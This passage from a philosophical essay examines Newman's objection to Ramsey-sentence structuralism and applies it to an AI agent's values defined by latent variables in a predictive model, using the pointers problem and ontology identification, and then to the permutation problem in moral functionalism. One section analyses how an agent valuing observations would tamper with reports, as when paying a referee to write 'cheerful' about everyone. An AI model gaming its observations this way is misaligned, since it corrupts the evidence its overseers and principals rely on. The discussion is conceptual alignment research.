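- Its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the world. Ketland calls such a model empirically correct.
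- Its domain of unobservable objects has the same number of members as the world's.

One direction is easy to prove. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations in the world realise the theory. Interpreting the theoretical terms as those relations in the actual world gives a model of the required kind.

The other direction is Newman's argument again, with two matchings in place of one. Suppose the theory has a suitable model. For the colour theory we can build one from numbers. Let 1, 2 and 3 be the observable objects, with 1 "red" and 2 "blue", and let 4 and 5 be the unobservable ones, with 4 an "S-particle" and 5 an "A-particle". Object 1 "contains" 4, and object 2 "contains" 5. Since the model is empirically correct, there is a matching φ of its observable objects with the real ones that preserves every observational relation: 1 goes to the tomato, 2 to the bluebell and 3 to the leaf.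 Since the numbers of unobservable objects agree, there is also a matching ψ of 4 and 5 with the two neutrinos. We can now carry everything else across. If C is the model's containment relation and K is one of its kinds of particle, define

C* = {(φ(x), ψ(y)) : C(x, y)} and K* = {ψ(y) : K(y)}.

Together, φ and ψ form an isomorphism from the model to the real objects with these new relations. The theory is true in the model, so it is true of the real objects under the new interpretation, which makes the Ramsey sentence true. We chose φ to fit the observable facts, but any one-to-one matching would work for ψ.

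### Where the 1985 claim fails

Ketland's conditions are a little stricter than those of Demopoulos and Friedman, who required only that the theory be consistent and its observational consequences true. The difference matters when the world is infinite. Ketland's 2009 paper mentions a counterexample that Johan van Benthem published in 1978. Put in terms of days, the example has a first day, and days go on forever after it. A theory contains the facts about the order of the days, and adds that some day is doomed, that the first day isn't doomed, and that the day after an undoomed day isn't doomed. The Ramsey sentence is false because no set of days can be the doomed ones: the axioms rule out the first day, then the next, and so on through all of them.

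Yet every observational consequence of the theory is true if the observational language can describe the days and their order but can't generalise about *sets* of days. No theory in a language this weak can exclude a longer calendar with extra days after all the ordinary ones. The extra days can be the doomed ones, so the theory is consistent and implies nothing false about the order of the days. Ketland also proves that, in a simpler, single-domain framework, the 1985 conditions are sufficient whenever the domain is finite. The error is therefore small, and the main conclusion still holds.

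The proof also depends on the second-order quantifiers being full, which means that the variable Z can take any set of pairs as a value. The relation that pairs the tomato with a distant neutrino is a set we assembled for the purpose, and it can realise the theory only because Z can take such a set as a value. On the logician Leon Henkin's reading, the variables may range over fewer relations, as long as these include every relation that a formula can define. In a finite world the variables still range over every relation, because a formula can define any finite relation by listing its pairs, as Newman's formula for a, α, β and γ does. In an infinite world their range might leave out the relation that the proof needs. Philosophers who want to block the proof usually go further and admit only natural properties and relations.

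Proving that every set of pairs exists in an infinite domain requires strong axioms of set theory, and Demopoulos and Friedman note that in the 1920s it was unclear whether these axioms belonged to logic. In the *Tractatus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that no claim about how many things exist belongs to logic. On his view, "some relation has structure W" would be an empirical statement if it were true at all. The statement would then not be a truth of logic, but accepting this view means giving up mathematics that physicists use every day. It also doesn't help with the teaspoon and the toothache, where we can write the relation out in full.

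### More than a number

A Ramsey sentence reduces to a claim about how many things there are only if we replace *every* non-logical term with a variable, including "red" and "blue". Otherwise it keeps all of the theory's observational content, and only what it adds to that content reduces to a claim about number. In the particle theory, for example, the Ramsey sentence is false if something is both red and blue, however many neutrinos there are. Philosophers sometimes overstate the objection. Worrall, who defends structural realism, wrote in 2007 that according to Newman a Ramsey sentence is essentially a constraint on how many things there are, so the Ramsey version of any theory is true in a large enough universe. Ketland corrects this in a blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013).

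The corrected objection is still serious for Worrall. He and Elie Zahar proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence captures its structural content. Believing that content was supposed to commit people to more than what they can observe, but to less than the whole theory. On Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about observable things. By Ketland's theorem, believing the Ramsey sentence means believing that the theory is right about observable things and adding a claim about the number of unobservable objects. It is hard to see why a realist would want to defend that claim in particular.

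### One filler or many

Newman's theorem supports two complaints that are easy to confuse. The triviality complaint is that learning that a role is filled is no discovery if something is bound to fill it. The indeterminacy complaint is that a word defined by a role has no definite reference if many things fill that role.

A role can be trivial or indeterminate without being both. For a pattern on four things, the number of realisers is 24 divided by the number of rearrangements of the things that leave the pattern unchanged. Only the rearrangement that moves nothing preserves a strict linear order, so there are 24 realisers. Newman's pattern, with one event related to the other three, has 4, one for each choice of the central event. If everything bears the relation to everything, itself included, all 24 rearrangements preserve the pattern, so it has exactly one realiser. "Some relation holds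 between everything and everything" is therefore determinate, though trivial. The original colour theory has three realisers, so "scarlatineal" is indeterminate, but the Ramsey sentence isn't trivial, because something both red and blue would refute it.

Carnap ran into indeterminacy in 1928, in his book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*. He wanted to define all scientific concepts from a single relation of remembered similarity between experiences, and then to define that relation as the only one with a certain structure. He saw that if we shuffle the experiences and carry the relation across, we get another relation with the same structure, so the definition doesn't pick out a single relation. Demopoulos and Friedman observe that he could have claimed only that *some* relation has the structure, but then he would have faced Newman's original objection. Instead, he required that the relation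 be "founded", roughly meaning natural and open to experience, and suggested treating this as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman that this is absurd.

Observational terms can keep a Ramsey sentence from being trivially true without determining what its theoretical terms refer to. In the world with two neutrinos, the particle theory is still true if we exchange the neutrinos' roles, so nothing determines which of them is the S-particle.

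### Two replies

Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that structural knowledge is uninformative. He concedes that a bare claim that some relation has a certain structure is uninformative, but argues that structural realists discover the structure of relations among observable things by investigation. They then use Russell's assumptions about causes and effects to infer that the corresponding relations among unobservable things have the same structure. He compares this to counting. Arithmetic alone gives 133 + 123 = 256, but someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and finds 256 altogether has still learned something about the objects. Likewise, he argues, finding a structure by experiment is worthwhile even though set theory already guarantees that structure.

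The comparison fails when someone makes a mistake. A person who miscounts and reports 255 objects has said something false, because a collection can't have both 255 and 256 members. But a physicist who misreads her instruments and attributes the wrong structure to the unobserved world has still said something true, if she claims only that some relation has that structure. A claim that no error could make false isn't worth much as a report of an experiment. Votsis would answer that observation privileges one structure over the others. It does, but only because he means the relation that *corresponds* to an observed one. On Russell's account that correspondence is causal, and if we know that a relation causes what we observe, we know more than its structure. So Votsis's argument is a good defence of something like Newman's amended theory, but a weak defence of the pure version. *Ramsey equivalence*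 likewise finds Peter Ainsworth's 2009 replies to Votsis convincing.

Votsis's answer to indeterminacy is stronger. Demopoulos and Friedman held that observation and structure can't determine which relation a theoretical term refers to, and that only a background theory can. Votsis replies, following Quine, that the words of the background theory need interpreting too, which takes a further background theory, and so on without end. If so, nobody can single out a relation uniquely, and structural realists are no worse off than anyone else. But the regress applies to "red" and "taller than" as much as to "electron", so it gives no reason to think that people know less about the unobserved world than about the observed one. Demopoulos and Friedman also doubted that anyone could explain reference from outside the language of physics. On their view, one has to start by using that language, so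 the regress doesn't start.

In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (2017), Sebastian Lutz replies by distinguishing two readings of Russell. On the first, we state our knowledge of the external world by replacing all of a theory's non-logical terms with variables, and Newman is right that this amounts to a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism, so we know how the world's relations are structured but not which object is which. Lutz argues that this knowledge is far from trivial, and that Newman's objection, on this reading, is just a statement of structural realism.

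Suppose four things have one definite relation, and we learn that it is a strict linear order. That rules out 65,512 of the 65,536 possible relations. The remaining 24 differ only in which thing occupies which place in the ranking, which is exactly the kind of ignorance Lutz describes. Ketland similarly concedes that if reality has certain distinguished relations of its own, then the claim that a mathematical structure is isomorphic to it is highly non-trivial.

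It is harder to decide which reading fits Russell. Newman quoted Russell's remark that the causes of musical notes form a series "in respect of some character which corresponds causally with pitch". The words "some character" suggest a bare existential claim, while "corresponds causally" suggests a definite relation. Russell's letter favours the definite reading, since he wrote that he had never really intended to say that people know only structure. But the informative reading uses a word that isn't part of logic or mathematics, whether it is "distinguished", "causal" or simply "the". It needs an explanation of why "older than" might be one of the world's own relations when an arbitrary set of pairs, such as one that ranks a teaspoon above a comet, is not. One proposal, in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, is to take relations "in intension", so that a relation is more than the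 set of pairs of which it is true.

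## Does a valued concept defined inside a predictive model inherit the objection?

Learning the structure of a specific relation can be informative, but learning only that some relation has that structure is almost uninformative. An agent's values could resemble either case. The agent may care about a specific thing that its model represents, or only about whatever plays a certain role in its predictions.

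### The pointers problem

Suppose an AI tries to find out what a woman values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. She probably won't notice it in a handful of pictures, so she ranks this world about as high as the same world without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, she ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. Wentworth uses this example in *The Pointers Problem* to distinguish how good a person thinks a world is from how good it is by her own standards.

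To serve those standards, an AI has to work with the latent variables her utility depends on, which belong to her model. These variables can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts her model also adopts its mistakes, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what she cares about.

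Watching her behaviour doesn't solve the problem, even if she is perfectly rational, because her choices depend only on her estimates and show nothing about how she values things she can't affect.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc gave "correspond" a precise meaning for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with probabilities that depend on the act and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. When the agent replaces an old model with a new one, it needs a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states t. The new utility of s is then the average of the old utilities:

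U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t).

De Blanc chooses φ together with a map in the opposite direction. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an act there and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the mismatches over all acts and in both directions, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

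In de Blanc's test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The search got stuck at several answers, but the best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. Under this map, the right-hand end still has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as one would hope.

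De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. These requirements conflict if the old model has a symmetry, which is an isomorphism τ from the model to itself that moves at least one state. If φ is an isomorphism from the new model to the old one, then φ followed by τ is a different isomorphism between the same two models, and structure alone cannot determine which one to use.

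A coin in a closed box has such a symmetry. The agent can wait or turn the box over, which also turns the coin over. Its camera always shows a closed box. The old model has the states "heads" and "tails", and the agent wants heads. The new model is identical except that its states are called a and b. Matching a with either heads or tails preserves every prediction. Splitting both new states evenly between heads and tails would respect the symmetry, but it gives a worse total because it loses the fact that the coin stays as it is when the agent waits. De Blanc's search would therefore tend towards one of the two perfect matches, depending on its random starting point. If the agent is sure that the present state is a, it should wait under one match and turn the box over under the other.

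The agent's beliefs can break the tie. If the agent was sure that the coin was heads up, and is now sure that the state is a, then a is presumably heads. De Blanc's criterion leaves out such beliefs, but they would be easy to add. The corridor wouldn't have this problem even if its two ends looked alike, since moving right repeatedly leads to only one of them. The method keeps the agent's acts and sensor readings fixed from one model to the next, so they serve as Lewis's old terms.

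### Newman's argument applied to values

Ramsey's method turns a valued concept into a sentence of this form: "There is a variable that generates the observations in this way, and more of it is better." An argument like Newman's would then run:

1. The agent's utility depends on a latent variable.
2. That variable is whatever stands in a certain probabilistic relation to the observations.
3. If the agent's predictions are coherent, some variable is bound to stand in that relation.
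4. Many variables stand in it, and they can take different values in the same situation.
5. So the agent's model leaves open which situations are better.

Premise 1 describes most human values. Premises 3 and 4 are checkable mathematical claims. The conclusion also requires that the variables in premise 4 lead to different choices, which depends on what the agent can do. Premise 2 is a claim about how the agent's concepts get their content, and it is the most doubtful.

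### A variable to fit any predictions

Latent variables are largely used to explain correlations. Fever and headaches tend to occur together, but among people with the same disease the correlation may disappear. So one common way to define a latent variable's role is to require that the observations be independent of each other given its value.

In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (1981), Suppes and Zanotti proved that some variable always fills this role if the observations are two-valued and have a joint probability distribution. Their construction gives the variable a separate value for each possible combination of observations. With two observations it has four values, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its value fixes every observation, so the observations are trivially independent given that value. Suppes and Zanotti called the variable artificial and thought it had little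 scientific interest.

The theorem has some content in physics, because certain quantum experiments produce results that have no joint distribution. But a predictive model is a joint distribution over observations, so the condition always holds for an agent. An agent that valued "whatever makes my observations independent" could therefore never discover that the thing it valued didn't exist, as chemists discovered about phlogiston.

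Newman's exception about number has a counterpart here in the number of values the variable may take. Suppose that exactly one of three lamps is lit, each with probability 1/3. If a two-valued variable Λ made the lamps independent, the covariance of lamps i and j would be bᵢbⱼVar(Λ), where bᵢ is the difference that Λ makes to the chance that lamp i is lit. The product of the three covariances would be (b₁b₂b₃)²Var(Λ)³, which can't be negative. But the actual covariances are all −1/9, so their product is negative. No two-valued variable can therefore make the lamps independent, although a three-valued one can. So the claim that a two-valued variable makes the lamps independent can be false, but it is false because of a fact about the lamps. This closely resembles Ketland's result that a Ramsey sentence adds only a number to a theory's observational content.

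### Three latents for two bits

Suppose a landlady wants a cheerful lodger. Two referees report on each candidate, and each report is 1 for "cheerful" or 0 for "gloomy". Call the reports X₁ and X₂. From long experience she knows that

P(1, 1) = P(0, 0) = 0.4 and P(1, 0) = P(0, 1) = 0.1.

At least three latent variables make the two reports independent.

- **A copy of X₁.** Given its value, the first report is fixed, and a fixed quantity is independent of everything. The second report matches it 80% of the time.
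- **A copy of X₂.** The same reasoning works with the referees exchanged.
- **A hidden fair coin Z.** Each referee reports Z but makes an error with probability e, independently of the other. The reports differ when exactly one referee errs, so 2e(1 − e) = 0.2, which gives e = ½(1 − √0.6), or about 0.113.

All three give exactly the same predictions. If "latent = 1" is good, though, they disagree about a candidate with the reports (1, 0). She is good if the latent is a copy of X₁, bad if it is a copy of X₂, and good with probability 0.5 if it is the coin. The last three columns of this table give the probability that each latent is 1:

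| Reports (X₁, X₂) | How often | Copy of X₁ | Copy of X₂ | Coin Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.984 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

There are infinitely many more. A fair coin that the referees report with error rates e₁ and e₂ also works whenever (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 0.6. So does 1 − Z, which reverses all the landlady's preferences.

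*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains Wyner's 1975 criterion, which is to choose, among the variables that make two observations independent, one that carries as little information about them as possible. The coin meets this criterion. It carries about 0.71 bits of information about the pair of reports, compared with 1 bit for either copy. But the criterion is an extra assumption, and it can select the wrong variable. If the second referee repeats what the first one told him and mishears one time in five, the copy of X₁ is the correct account and the coin corresponds to nothing.

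Other assumptions can do better. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do neural networks learn world models?*, prove that a network trained on many tasks can recover the variables that generated its data if it is biased towards a certain kind of simple function. Recovery also depends on the network's architecture.

The landlady could make the role more specific by requiring each referee to err with probability 0.113, which rules out both copies and 1 − Z. But more than one variable still fills the role. Let Z′ be equal to Z when the reports agree and to 1 − Z when they differ. When the reports differ, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is 1 − Z. So Z′ has exactly the same probabilistic relation to the reports as Z does, although the two variables disagree about every candidate with mixed reports, a fifth of the total.

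Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for almost a century. Charles Spearman explained the correlations between scores on different tests by a single hidden factor, general intelligence or *g*. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as *g*. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, shows how weakly these variables can correlate, even when every parameter of the model is known. If the best estimate of the factor from the test scores has a correlation of ρ with the factor itself, two variables that fit the model equally well can have a correlation as low as 2ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.9 this is 0.62. For ρ = 0.71 it is about zero, so two variables could both count as intelligence under the model and be almost uncorrelated.

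The gap closes as the number of tests grows, and more referees would help the landlady in the same way. With nine referees making independent errors at the same rate, the majority is wrong about Z only 0.15% of the time. Any two variables that fill the role can then disagree about at most 0.31% of candidates. A copy of X₁ no longer comes close to filling the role, because the other eight reports are still correlated once X₁ is given. Adding relations doesn't help in Newman's purely structural case, since one matching carries them all across together, whereas the landlady's reports are fixed variables and any proposed latent variable has to fit all of them.

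### When the choice of latent affects what an agent does

Whether these differences matter in practice depends on the agent's options. Let x now stand for everything the agent observes, including what it observes after it acts. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) Σ_λ P(λ | x, a) U(λ).

Suppose that none of the available acts changes what the observations indicate about the latent variable, so that P(λ | x, a) = P(λ | x). The inner sum then depends only on x, and we can call it u(x):

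u(x) = Σ_λ P(λ | x) U(λ) = E[U(Λ) | x].

Substituting this into the first equation gives

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) u(x).

The latent variable no longer appears, so an agent that values only its observations, according to u, makes the same choices as the agent that cares about Λ.

If a good latent has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0, the last three columns of the table are the three versions of u. They can lead to different choices. Suppose the landlady must choose between a candidate with the reports (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). She takes the first if she values the copy of X₁, the second if she values the copy of X₂, and is indifferent if she values the coin. Choosing a lodger doesn't affect how the reports relate to anyone's mood, so the condition holds. But Z and Z′ have the same u, so for choices of this kind it makes no difference which of them she values.

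The condition fails when an act interferes with the observations. Suppose the landlady can pay the first referee to write "cheerful" about everyone. The second report for a random candidate is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so the average of u for the coin rises from 0.5 to (0.984 + 0.5)/2 = 0.742, although the chance that the candidate is cheerful is still 0.5. Someone who maximises u would pay the referee, but someone who maximises U would have no reason to.

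It also fails when an act changes the latent variable without changing the observations. An anonymous gift might cheer up a rejected candidate whom the landlady will never hear about again. The landlady's observations are the same whether or not she sends the gift, so u gives her no reason to send it. Valuing Z and valuing Z′ also lead to different judgments of such acts. For a gloomy candidate with mixed reports, Z is 0 and Z′ is 1. Cheering up this candidate after the reports are in changes Z to 1 and Z′ to 0, so anyone who valued Z′ would object.

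Economists rely on a very similar condition when they can't wait to observe a long-term outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) estimates the long-term effect of a job-training programme from short-term results such as employment in the first year and a half. It uses other data to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results, then measures the programme's effect on that prediction, which has the same form as u(x). This gives the right answer if participants were assigned in a suitably random way, if the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results, and if the results predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. In a Californian experiment, six quarters of data were enough to come close to the effect measured over nine years. But smaller school classes may raise later earnings by improving skills that test scores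 don't capture, and an index based on test scores would then be biased. Economists can eventually check their index against people's actual earnings, whereas an agent may never observe the latent variable it values.

The condition always holds if x includes a record of the agent's own acts. The landlady can then value "no news after sending a gift" more than "no news after doing nothing". A utility function over histories of acts and observations can therefore reproduce any agent's choices, as long as the agent's model stays the same. But such a function gives the wrong results when the model changes. Suppose the landlady finds out that the first referee has recently started to call everyone cheerful. For a new candidate with the reports (1, 0), the chance that Z is 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.113. If her utility depends on Z, she revises her view of the candidate without changing her values. If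 she had kept only the old table, she would still treat the candidate as if the chance were 0.5.

### In the model and in the world

Premise 2 poorly describes a variable inside an agent by treating it as nothing more than whatever fills a role. Suppose the landlady is a computer program with a variable Z in its memory, and its utility function takes Z as input. A programmer can find the valued variable by checking what the utility function reads, without knowing the variable's role. Z′ is easy to define from Z and the two reports, but the program never computes it, and nothing the program does depends on it. So although many variables fit the role, there is a definite fact about which one the program uses. This is like asking about the structure of a relation we have already been given, so Newman's objection doesn't apply. Finding the valued variable is harder in a brain or a trained neural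 network, where nobody has labelled the variables, but we can still examine the mechanism as well as its predictions.

Finding out what Z stands for in the world is a separate problem. Suppose there have been 1,000 candidates, with reports in exactly the expected proportions. A counterpart for Z must be a set containing about 394 of the 400 candidates with two favourable reports, half of the 200 with mixed reports, and about 6 of the 400 with two unfavourable ones. The cheerful candidates may form such a set, but we can also form one by picking the right number at random from each group, in more than 10⁸³ ways. This is Newman's construction again. The reports rule out most of the roughly 10³⁰¹ sets of candidates, which is more than a purely structural description could do, but they come nowhere near singling out the cheerful ones.

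Most of these sets interest no one, and a third referee's reports would eliminate nearly all of them. One more serious rival is the set of people who are good at seeming cheerful to referees. New referees of the same kind wouldn't eliminate this set, because their reports would depend on the same talent. *The Pointers Problem* suggests that some concepts, such as "tree", are less vulnerable to this problem, because examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien could recognise the pattern.

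The psychologists' dispute over *g* depends on the same distinction. According to Peeters, Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that there is no special problem of indeterminacy, only uncertainty about the factor's value, which a probability distribution can express. Maraun replied in 1996 that many different variables satisfy the definition, so there isn't one factor to be uncertain about. Bartholomew's answer is adequate for the landlady's own deliberations, in which Z is a single variable and she needs only a chance of 0.5 to calculate expected utility. Maraun has the better argument about what Z refers to if only its statistical role connects it with the candidates.

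One could try dropping the requirement that Z correspond to something in the world. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to fictional things, and treats a creature in a television programme as real to the extent that it gives a compact account of the images on the screen. By that standard, Z is real if it gives a compact account of the reports. This may explain how the landlady can reason about Z and change her mind about it, much as Ramsey thought people could reason about the characters in a story. But she wanted a cheerful lodger, and Z could give a compact account of the references even if the lodger isn't cheerful.

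So Newman's objection doesn't show that it is indeterminate which variable an agent values. It does apply to the link between that variable and the world if the link is only a statistical role, although observations limit how many things can fill the role. Another agent that wants to help the landlady has to find this link. So does the landlady if she adopts a new model without the variable Z, because she can no longer point to the variable that her utility function takes as input. She has to look for something in the new model that does what Z did, and several things may do it equally well.

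## Moral terms defined by a network of platitudes, and the permutation problem

Some moral philosophers define right and wrong by role, and they too have had to ask what happens when several things fill a role equally well. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed such a definition in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), and Jackson developed it in his book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). According to van Roojen's (1995) review of the paper, they wanted to show that moral judgments can be beliefs about how things are and still have more than an accidental connection with motivation. On their view, called moral functionalism, a moral word gets its meaning from its place in a theory that ordinary people already hold. This unwritten theory, which Jackson and Pettit call folk morality, consists of platitudes about right and wrong, good and bad.

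### Three kinds of clause

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) sort the platitudes into three kinds. Input clauses go from a nonmoral description to a moral verdict. For example, killing is typically wrong, and one very often ought to tell the truth. Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other. One candidate is that people always ought to do whatever is best. Philosophers who find this too demanding would probably still accept another, that doing what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

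To define the moral terms, join all the clauses into one long sentence T and replace each moral term with a variable, as in Lewis's method. An act y is then right if and only if

∃x₁…∃xₙ [y has xᵢ ∧ T(x₁, …, xₙ)],

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". In words, a right act has the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality. Since the formula contains no moral terms, the nonmoral facts settle which acts are right. Jackson and Pettit think this explains why nearly everyone accepts that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some nonmoral way.

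Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about moral theories. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Their critics object that this can make it right to punish an innocent person, that it never allows anyone to do less than the best, and that nobody could live up to it. These objections concern an input clause, an internal role clause and an output clause, respectively. Jackson and Pettit argue that if utilitarians answered every objection of these kinds, the debate would be over, because the utilitarians would have shown that their theory fits everything that gives "right" its meaning. The debate might also end simply because the clauses are the best evidence anyone has about what is right.

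### Colours that trade places

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that definitions of this kind can fail to distinguish the terms they define. He called this the permutation problem and explained it first with colours. Red things look red and yellow things look yellow to people with normal sight in ordinary light, and orange is between red and yellow. Once variables replace the colour words, these platitudes are still true if red and yellow are swapped.

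Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, works through a similar case. Red is the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and an experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. These two definitions are circular. Replacing both terms with variables removes the circle, but then green and the experience of green fit just as well, as does any other colour paired with its experience. Adding more colour names makes the problem worse, because each name adds another choice about which colour it refers to.

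Resemblances between colours don't by themselves settle which colour each name refers to. Suppose six colours form a circle (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple), and the platitudes mention only which colours are neighbours. There are then twelve ways to assign the names, because "red" can go to any of the six colours and the other names can follow in either direction round the circle. If we add that blood is red, two ways remain. Lewis's next example, that well-watered leaves are green, doesn't help, because green is opposite red and so has the same position in both. His third example, that the sky is blue, leaves only one. Real colours are less symmetrical, since the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Still, Lewis thought that resemblances could identify further colours only after examples had identified some.

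### A network of three moral terms

Smith thought that moral terms were open to the same problem, because so many of the platitudes about them connect one moral term with another. Here is a small network of such platitudes:

1. No act is both required and forbidden.
2. An act is optional exactly when it is neither required nor forbidden.
3. An act is required exactly when refraining from it is forbidden.

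If we exchange "required" and "forbidden" throughout, the first two clauses mean the same as before. The third becomes "An act is forbidden exactly when refraining from it is required", which follows from the original if refraining from refraining is the same as acting. So if the properties that people call "required", "forbidden" and "optional" make the network true, they also make it true when the first two are swapped.

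Suppose Nora has three choices. She can keep a promise or break it, torture a stranger or leave him alone, and wear a blue shirt or not. On the intended interpretation, she must keep the promise and leave the stranger alone, and the shirt is up to her. On the swapped one, she must break the promise and torture the stranger. If any set of acts counts as a property, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 realisers in all, because for each choice the first option can be required and the second forbidden, or the reverse, or both can be optional.

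Now add a descriptive clause:

4. Torturing a stranger is forbidden.

This excludes the swapped interpretation by breaking the symmetry that made the swap possible. But nine realisers remain, and in three of them Nora must break her promise. Adding the clauses that keeping promises is required and that the choice of shirt is optional reduces the nine to one. A single descriptive clause therefore stops the swap, but a unique realiser requires enough clauses to settle every independent choice.

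Jackson and Pettit's formula gives sensible results only if the realiser is unique, since it counts an act as required if *any* realiser makes it required. Under the first three clauses alone, one realiser makes torture required and another makes it forbidden. The formula then counts torture as both, which contradicts the first clause. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, similarly objects that Jackson assumes only one set of properties fits folk morality. If the constraints of folk morality are loose enough to guarantee that some set of properties fits them, he argues, several sets may fit them.

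Lewis's original rule avoids the contradiction, but it implies that moral words name nothing if folk morality has two realisers. By 1997 Lewis had softened the rule. He now thought that a term is indeterminate between its realisers if they are much alike, and fails to refer only if they are very different. This helps with borderline cases, but not with a choice between torturing a stranger and leaving him alone.

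### Swapping properties and building new ones

The permutation problem and Newman's objection both arise when variables replace words and an unintended realiser fits, but they depend on different conditions. If the network T(x, y, z) is equivalent to T(y, x, z), and the properties P, Q and R realise it in that order, then so do Q, P and R. This proof makes no assumption about how many things there are or whether every set of things counts as a property, but it does need the symmetry, which clause 4 removes.

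Newman's construction works without any symmetry between terms. The claim that some relation ranks four things from first to last contains only one theoretical term, so there is nothing to swap it with, but it still has 24 realisers. To find them we have to assemble new relations out of pairs of things, so someone who refuses to count arbitrary sets as properties can resist the construction. This refusal doesn't prevent a swap, because being required and being forbidden are already accepted as properties.

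### How much description the definition needs

The input clauses in Jackson and Pettit's 2023 chapter provide an answer to Smith's problem, though the chapter doesn't discuss it. Folk morality includes more than connections between moral terms. Parents teach children what "wrong" means partly by pointing to examples and explaining which features make them wrong, much as Lewis's examples of blood and the sky distinguish the colours. Output clauses also help, since people tend to do what they believe is required of them but not what they believe is forbidden.

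A property can satisfy all these clauses without being a moral property. A country's law requires some acts, forbids others and leaves the rest optional. It forbids torture, and people tend to do what they believe it requires. Being legally required and being legally forbidden therefore satisfy clauses 1 to 4 and the output clause, at least if the legal code is consistent. To exclude them, we need a case where law and morality differ, such as a promise to visit a friend in hospital, which few courts would enforce.

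Each such clause also has to use nonmoral words. If "murder" means wrongful killing, "Murder is wrong" is true whatever property "wrong" stands for. "Intentional killing is wrong" is more informative, but most people would make exceptions for cases such as self-defence, which is presumably why Jackson and Pettit say that killing is *typically* wrong. Suppose there have been ten killings, and "typically" means at least eight of them. Then there are 56 possible sets of wrong killings. The clause still rules out the swap, since if at least eight of the ten are required, at most two can be forbidden. But it doesn't determine which killings are the exceptions.

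The rivals that matter most to moral philosophers are more alike than morality and the law. Suppose one candidate for rightness is producing the most happiness and another is respecting everyone's rights. On either candidate, Nora should normally keep her promise and leave the stranger alone, but the two can differ on whether to punish an innocent man to prevent a riot. A clause about such cases would decide between them, but people disagree about these cases, so there may be no platitude to add. The clauses that nearly everyone accepts are easily enough to distinguish right from wrong, but probably not enough to choose between serious moral theories.

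### The morality people would arrive at

Jackson's solution is to define moral terms by a better theory than people's current one, which he calls mature folk morality. This is the theory people will hold, or would hold, after enough debate and critical reflection. If everyone would eventually agree about the innocent man, the mature theory contains the missing clause, even though nobody can state it yet.

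Jackson hoped for such agreement but did not think it certain. He accepted that if different groups would end up with different theories, "right" means something different for each group. Jackson and Pettit also allow for this, saying that there may turn out to be a degree of indeterminacy. They defend optimism by pointing out that philosophers who publish moral arguments must think they have some chance of persuading people. But Stephen Yablo observes in *Red, Bitter, Best*, about a similar argument in Jackson's book, that people have enough reason to debate if they hope to find a basis for agreement, even if they don't expect to find one.

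Yablo also sees a threat of circularity. Future moralists might be misled by self-interest or poor analogies, and nobody today has agreed to defer to them if that happens, so the theory that counts has to be one that people would reach by thinking carefully and reasonably. But "reasonable" is itself evaluative. If it means whatever fills the "reasonable" role in a mature theory of reasons, then the mature theory is the one people would reach by reasoning in a way that is reasonable according to that same theory. Two incompatible theories could both pass that test. Yablo thinks that "reasonable" might still stand for a definite property, but that only someone who already knew which property could use Jackson's instructions to identify it. He thinks it equally possible that many properties fit the role and none has a special claim to the name.

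Colour words don't depend on an ideal future theory, although different people may define them by different examples. Lewis defined "red" as the colour of the diagonal stripe on an Australian football club's jersey, an example unfamiliar to people who follow only rugby. He inferred that the two groups' definitions pick out the same things, because the groups never seem to misunderstand each other about what is red. The same inference doesn't work for "right", because people who would define it by different examples often disagree about which acts are right, even when they agree on the facts.

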